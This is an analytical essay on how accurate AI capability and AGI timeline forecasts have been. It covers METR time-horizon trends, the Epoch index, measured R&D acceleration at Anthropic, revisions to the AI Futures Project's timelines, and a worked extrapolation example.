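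Measurements since then have not settled the dispute. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes, a constant doubling time of 104 days gives 40 hours after 18 months. A doubling time that starts at 4.5 months and shrinks by 10% with each doubling gives 40 hours after 19 months. The two curves are indistinguishable so far, but the shrinking doubling time reaches a working year of 2,000 hours in September 2027, and the constant one in April 2028. titotal was right that the 2025 data did not support a curve with a shrinking doubling time. The doubling time has since become shorter, as that curve predicted, though changes in METR's tasks make it hard to say by how much.

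### The Epoch index and the speed-up at Anthropic

A single set of tasks soon becomes too easy, so Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Because the benchmarks overlap in difficulty, the index can compare old and new models that were tested on different ones. The units are arbitrary, with GPT-5 set at 150.

Growth in the index roughly doubled in early 2024, around the time that METR's trend sped up. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Extrapolating at that rate from GPT-5's release in August 2025 gives a score of about 168 in November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, beating GPT-6 Astra's record of 169 and putting it about five months ahead of the trend. One model is weak evidence of a new rate. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real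 work?* (Hong, 2026) found that even the models at the top of the index fell short of what Epoch expects of its employees.

Stronger evidence of acceleration came from inside Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which includes models the company has not released. In a chart reproduced in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the growth rate rises from about 15 points a year to about 29 after October 2025.

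Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the new rate of improvement is 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. The 1.4 figure could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. As with the older forecasts, the choice of method adds uncertainty that the statistical range leaves out.

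Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR guessed AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain it. Outsiders can't check either claim well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

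### How the dates for an automated coder moved

The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, revises its dates every few months. Its main milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The table gives the median dates of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, except in the first and last rows.

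| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 most likely, median later | 2027 most likely, median later |
| December 2025 | automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | automated coder | slightly earlier | slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | probably 2027 | probably 2027 |

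AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April revision. Based on METR's new tasks and new models, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant four-month doubling time, that change alone moves the date about six months earlier, so part of the revision came from a new opinion about the threshold rather than from the trend.

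By August the group preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, rather than time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. Their new method extrapolates the doubling of the gain in engineers' speed, which is 0.5 if AI makes them 1.5 times as fast. The change in method moved the dates only a little.

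METR's report on Anthropic then changed these forecasts a lot. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reasoned that if progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. That put the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November 2026.

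All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. This is an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. It is a harder milestone than the automated coder, yet in August Kokotajlo put the chance of reaching it before 2029 at only 50%.

They checked the new date against several simple extrapolations. Extending the recent improvement in research taste (the ability to choose promising experiments) gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI already does gave late 2027, and extending engineers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate, the median date was February 2027.

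The agreement among these results is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them rely on the same few months of data from one company. The filtered model is especially hard to trust because it keeps only the small fraction of simulated futures that happened to match an outcome to which the model had assigned a very low probability, and those futures may match it for the wrong reasons. The paper that presents the model does not settle on an explanation for its failure.

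### Which way the errors ran

The next table expresses the forecasts that can be scored as date errors.

| Forecast | Made | Forecast date | Outcome | Date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on MATH | 2021 | 2025 | June 2022 | −3 years |
| 12-hour horizon on the seven-month trend | March 2025 | March 2027 | February 2026 | −13 months |
| 40-hour horizon on the seven-month trend | March 2025 | April 2028 | autumn 2026 | about −1½ years |
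| Eight-hour horizon (Greenblatt's fast case) | 2025 | August 2025 | by February 2026 | up to +6 months |
| *AI 2027*'s measured quantities | April 2025 | end of 2025 | early 2026 | +3 to +5 months |
| 24-hour horizon (Cotra) | January 2026 | December 2026 | by autumn 2026 | at least −3 months |
| Seven-minute horizon without written reasoning | spring 2026 | 2028 | by autumn 2026 | at least −1 year |

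The forecasts that were too slow mostly extended a long-run rate through a period when progress was speeding up. Cotra allowed for some acceleration, but not enough. The two forecasts that were too fast assumed a large jump within months. In the older record, by contrast, most events came later than forecast or never happened.

The errors are small in years but large relative to the short forecast periods. The 40-hour horizon took about half as long to reach as the seven-month trend implied. Fye and colleagues' rule allows an error of up to 30% of the forecast period, and at most one of the seven forecasts, Cotra's, would pass.

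The table leans towards forecasts that were too slow partly because of which dates can be scored. In late 2026, a forecast that an event will happen in 2028 can enter the table only if the event has already happened, so forecasts that turn out to be too early are still missing. Forecasts for a fixed date in the past or near future don't have this problem, and they are split, with *AI 2027* and Greenblatt too fast and Cotra too slow.

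None of these forecasts has been tested over more than about four years, and most covered less than two. Clock-speed forecasts comparable to Moore's also looked accurate or slightly cautious for the first few years after publication. The AI record therefore supports wide error margins in both directions for forecasts one or two years ahead, and provides no direct evidence about dates ten years away.

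## What does the record imply for a dated AGI forecast?

People draw three lessons from this record. Some heavily discount any new fitted date because so many earlier ones have failed. Others reply that technology trends usually hold for a few years, and that people who doubted the AI trends were often wrong. A third group accepts the trends but doubts that the quantities on the graphs amount to AGI.

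### The case for a heavy discount

Birchenall, the economist who reviewed the 2026 doomsday date, took it as a warning against extrapolating from exceptional periods. Smil, who checked Marchetti's energy forecasts, has argued that Moore's law gives people false expectations of other technologies. Neither was writing mainly about AGI, but the argument applies to it because AI has been improving at an exceptional rate. Such trends eventually end, and the fitted curve doesn't show when.

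AGI forecasts also have a discouraging history. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND research report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites a finding by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala that forecasters tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. The finding rests on limited data, but if it is right, such forecasts are worthless because the predicted date moves back as fast as time passes.

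Recent AGI forecasts have instead moved earlier. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a median date of 2060, 38 years away, for machines that outperform people at every task. In a 2023 survey, the median was 2047, 24 years away. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to 2033 in early 2026, so the expected wait fell from about 50 years to seven. The new dates may still be wrong, and Metaculus uses a less demanding definition of AGI than many others.

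Forecast dates can be wrong in either direction, which is the main problem with discounting them. Cheap batteries arrived 26 years before experts expected them, and most of the AI forecasts that have come due underestimated the pace of progress. A history of failure is therefore a reason to widen the range around a date, but not by itself a reason to move the date later.

Fye and colleagues' sample gives a rough idea of how much to widen the range around a forecast date. About 38% of its forecasts for the next ten years were accurate to within 30% of the forecast period. For an event forecast 30 months ahead, that means nine months either way. Someone who knew nothing else about the forecast would give it a little under a 40% chance of being that accurate, and divide the remaining probability between the event happening earlier, later or never.

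Widening a forecast's range makes very late dates more likely, because an event can't happen before today but can be delayed indefinitely. If a 30-month forecast could be wrong by a factor of two, the range runs from 15 to 60 months. The median can stay at 30 months while the average moves later.

### The case for trusting short trends

The best argument for taking AI trends seriously is that even Cotra, who allowed for growth above the long-run trend, soon found her forecast for 2026 much too low. Outright sceptics have done worse. In March 2022 Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI methods, published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Three months later the best score on the MATH benchmark jumped from about 7% to 50%. Marcus was also writing about reliability, which is still a problem, but as a forecast of benchmark scores his title would have been badly wrong.

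Sarma and colleagues add that AI trends such as computing power, benchmark scores and time horizons can be checked against one another. Agreement among them should give a forecaster more confidence than one fitted line would.

The AI record mostly shows that trends have kept their direction but not their rates. The seven-month doubling time proved too long, and the trend for models working without written reasoning broke after seven years. Most of these misses share one cause, the acceleration since 2024, so there are fewer independent tests than misses.

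Better models of the trend have not solved this. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their dates had hardly changed and that they were "somewhat more confident" because their model and evidence had improved. Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic contradicted that model. Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, Lifland and colleagues now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They were right to update, but readers should allow for another surprise of the same size, in either direction.

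### Which earlier dates does an AGI date resemble?

A forecast of when AI will reach a particular time horizon extends a fast exponential to a threshold, as forecasts of Moore's component counts and the chip industry's clock speeds did. The component-count dates were right to within about a year and the clock-speed dates were off by 15 years, so the resemblance alone is weak evidence of how accurate the AI forecast will be. Moore's second forecast held up because he broke the growth into its sources and asked which one was about to run out.

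The computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, while the computation a dollar buys has grown about 50% a year. Spending must make up most of the difference by growing about 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, a $1 billion training run becomes an $11 billion run after two years, a $130 billion run after four and a $1.4 trillion run, more than 1% of world output, after six. Companies could plausibly sustain this growth for a few years, but forecasters can't assume it will continue until 2040 unless AI itself makes the world much richer.

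Another source of growth may run out sooner. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about METR's January 2026 revision, calculates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. Companies can increase the computing used for this training quickly while it is a small part of the budget, but after that it can grow only about as fast as the budget itself. The slowdown had not appeared by November, when METR's figure was a doubling every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year.

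If AI levels off before it reaches AGI, the closest precedent is a forecast of a logistic curve's ceiling. The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects current language models to fall short because they can't plan and have no internal model of the physical world. Smooth progress so far neither refutes nor supports him, because forecasters can't determine a ceiling from early data. They would have to identify the limit from evidence other than the curve, as engineers did with heat in computer chips. One possible limit is the supply of training data. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that models will use up the stock of good public text between 2026 and 2032, though nobody knows how far artificial data can replace it.

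Some measures of AGI also have a built-in maximum. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues score models on ten mental abilities, with 100% meaning the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, released 29 months later, scored 57%. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% in early 2029. A logistic curve through them reaches 90% at about the same time but doesn't reach 99% until late 2033. Two points are far too few for a forecast, but the example shows how much the date can depend on whether AGI means 90% or 99%.

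Forecasts with a shrinking doubling time resemble von Foerster's, and the date when their curve reaches infinity is useless as an AGI date. The earlier part of the curve can still give a sensible date for reaching a given threshold, provided that whatever shortens the doubling time keeps operating until then.

### Does feedback make the dates earlier or later?

Population growth stopped accelerating when larger economies no longer led to larger families. The equivalent feedback loop in AI is better models helping researchers build still better ones. Unlike von Foerster, today's forecasters can measure part of the loop directly.

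METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people spent eight hours making a training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is good evidence that newer models help more with such work, but improvements in a script's speed are unusually easy to measure, and the pilot covered only one task.

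Measurements matter here because people judge their own speed badly. In a 2025 trial by METR, which Sarma and colleagues summarize, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the engineers' reports behind their mid-2028 date may be too optimistic.

Faster researchers also don't speed up progress by the same factor, because they still need computing power for experiments and ideas may get harder to find. Sarma and colleagues describe a view that such bottlenecks could leave a decade or more between fully automated research and superintelligence. Shortages of electricity, chips or money could cause similar delays.

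Modis's test helps to sort these influences by whether the past data already reflect events of that kind. Growth since late 2025 reflects some help from AI researchers' own models, as well as ordinary delays in building data centres. It does not reflect fully automated research, which could make an extrapolated date much too late, or an international halt to training, which could make it much too early.

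The forecasts could also help cause a halt. Lifland and colleagues published their 2027 date with a call for an industry-wide pause and an international agreement. If governments and companies took their advice, the resulting pause would make the date wrong.

### Is the link to AGI the weakest point?

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the graphs themselves are misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for the same model and 41 times Google's. For the best models of September 2026, benchmarks implied a horizon of 26.7 hours. OpenAI's internal figure works out to about 12 minutes.

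A large gap is not surprising. METR says its tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a computer, whereas most jobs involve other people and less definite goals. Models do substantially worse when people grade the work as a whole. METR also times people who are new to the project, so an eight-hour task in its set may take an experienced employee much less time.

Part of Naam's gap may come from the 80% standard, though. If a fifth of the tasks in a company's records were impossible for any model, perhaps because the model lacked access to a file, the success rate could never exceed 80%. The measured horizon would be close to zero however capable the model was. Naam answers the objection about impossible tasks, and the size of the gap remains uncertain.

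Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic objection that nobody has a scale on which each extra point means the same improvement in AI, the way each degree on a thermometer means the same change in temperature. Benchmarks can therefore rank models without showing how much better one is than another. This undermines many claims that AI is speeding up or slowing down. It matters less for predicting when a score will pass a given level, because that doesn't require all points to be equal. But the lack of such a scale does make it hard to say which level counts as AGI.

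Epoch AI tested the link between index scores and useful work by giving models its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65%. In November, Hong reported results for six models. Two of them, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly level on Epoch's index, but Fable scored 82% on the staff tasks and Astra 65%. Someone who had used Fable's results to convert index scores into staff-task scores would have overestimated Astra's by 17 points.

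None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. In research work they reused existing ideas, kept their first attempts, and chose their own output over better work by people. An average of 82% can be much further from automation than it sounds. If a model meets each of a task's ten requirements 82% of the time, independently, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time. To meet all ten half the time, it would have to meet each one 93% of the time.

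Epoch is a small organization, and its tasks may not be typical, but other results also show uneven progress. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply to choosing a research direction. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models did worse on METR's open-ended tasks. Progress differs even between fields where answers are easy to check. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives that model 170 points for mathematics and 164 for software, a difference of about five months of progress at 14 points a year.

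Benchmarks can also understate what models can do. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities, so the test had become too easy to date further progress. METR still thought the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model chose poor measures of success in an open-ended task. The software tasks hardly tested the ability to choose such measures well.

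### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will reach a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a person a working month (167 hours) or a working year (2,000 hours). The wait is the number of doublings in task length still needed, multiplied by the average number of months per doubling.

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its older tasks, so a cautious forecaster might start from 16 hours. Going from 16 to 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings, which is 14 months if each doubling takes four months and 24 months if each takes seven. Going from 16 to 2,000 hours takes 28 months at the faster rate and 49 at the slower one.

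On METR's newer tasks, GPT-6 Astra has a time horizon of about 40 hours, or one working week. The table starts from that figure in September 2026. On the accelerating curve, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. On the slowing curve, the first doubling also takes four months, but each later one takes 20% longer than the one before. This returns the doubling time to about seven months by late 2027, in line with the slowdown predicted in *METR Time Horizons*. The last column assumes that horizons on ordinary work are 33 times shorter, as in Naam's comparison with OpenAI.

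| Curve | 167 hours | 2,000 hours | 2,000 hours of ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | May 2027 | March 2028 | December 2028 |
| Doubling every 4 months | May 2027 | August 2028 | April 2030 |
| Slowing | June 2027 | September 2029 | September 2036 |
| Doubling every 7 months | November 2027 | December 2029 | December 2032 |

Three of the four curves give dates for the working month that fall within about a month of each other, so it hardly matters yet whether the curve speeds up or slows down. The curves' dates span 21 months for the working year and almost eight years for ordinary work.

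The link and the slope matter about equally. Naam's 33-fold gap adds five doublings to the 5.6 needed for a working year, which nearly doubles the wait. Lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven adds 75% to the wait. These effects multiply, so uncertainty about both gives a much wider range of dates than uncertainty about either alone. Naam's ratio applies to an 80% success rate, so using it at 50% is a simplification. If the gap is growing, as he also argues, a fixed ratio would give dates that are too early.

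Even with a perfectly chosen curve, noise would cause errors in the forecast date. With seven years of data and the average noise that Farmer and Lafond found for fast-improving technologies, a forecast of a date two years away is typically wrong by about 15 months. The seven-month trend's two-year forecast for a 12-hour horizon missed by 13 months.

None of the dates in the table is an AGI date, because software is only part of cognitive work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other tasks, including self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but different horizons, and expects horizons across all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If growth rates are similar, each factor of ten by which a field's horizon is shorter than software's delays its date by 13 months if horizons double every four months,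 or by 23 months if they double every seven. A definition of AGI that includes the fields with the shortest horizons could therefore give a much later date from the same software trend.

### What should a dated forecast publish?

Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions stress-test influential AGI models and compare their predictions with outcomes. They can do this only if the forecaster publishes enough detail beforehand:

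- The definition of AGI, in terms that someone else could apply. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its co-founder Greg Brockman said that AGI had arrived, according to Latent Space. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, by contrast, the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later than the date for machines that outperform people at every task. A forecast should also specify whether the system must merely exist inside a company, be in wide use, or have visible effects on the economy.
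- The threshold that stands for AGI, including the set of tasks, the success rate and the reason for choosing that level. If the tasks later change, the forecaster should keep reporting results on the old ones for as long as they remain informative.
- The dates from rival curves, with a reason for preferring one. At a minimum these should include constant, slowing and accelerating growth.
- A hindcast of every curve. For example, the four curves above can start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59-minute horizon in February 2025. They then give a 40-hour horizon in late July 2026 (accelerating), December 2026 (four months), November 2027 (slowing) and April 2028 (seven months). If the true date was September 2026, the first two were off by less than three months. That is weaker support than it looks, because the four-month doubling time was chosen with knowledge of the growth since 2025.
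- The full probability distribution, including the chance that the event never happens, and any conditions. "No substantial slowdown" needs a definition, such as no pause in training longer than three months. One AGI date gives only one test, so the forecaster should also attach probabilities to several nearer milestones, such as a 167-hour horizon by June 2027.
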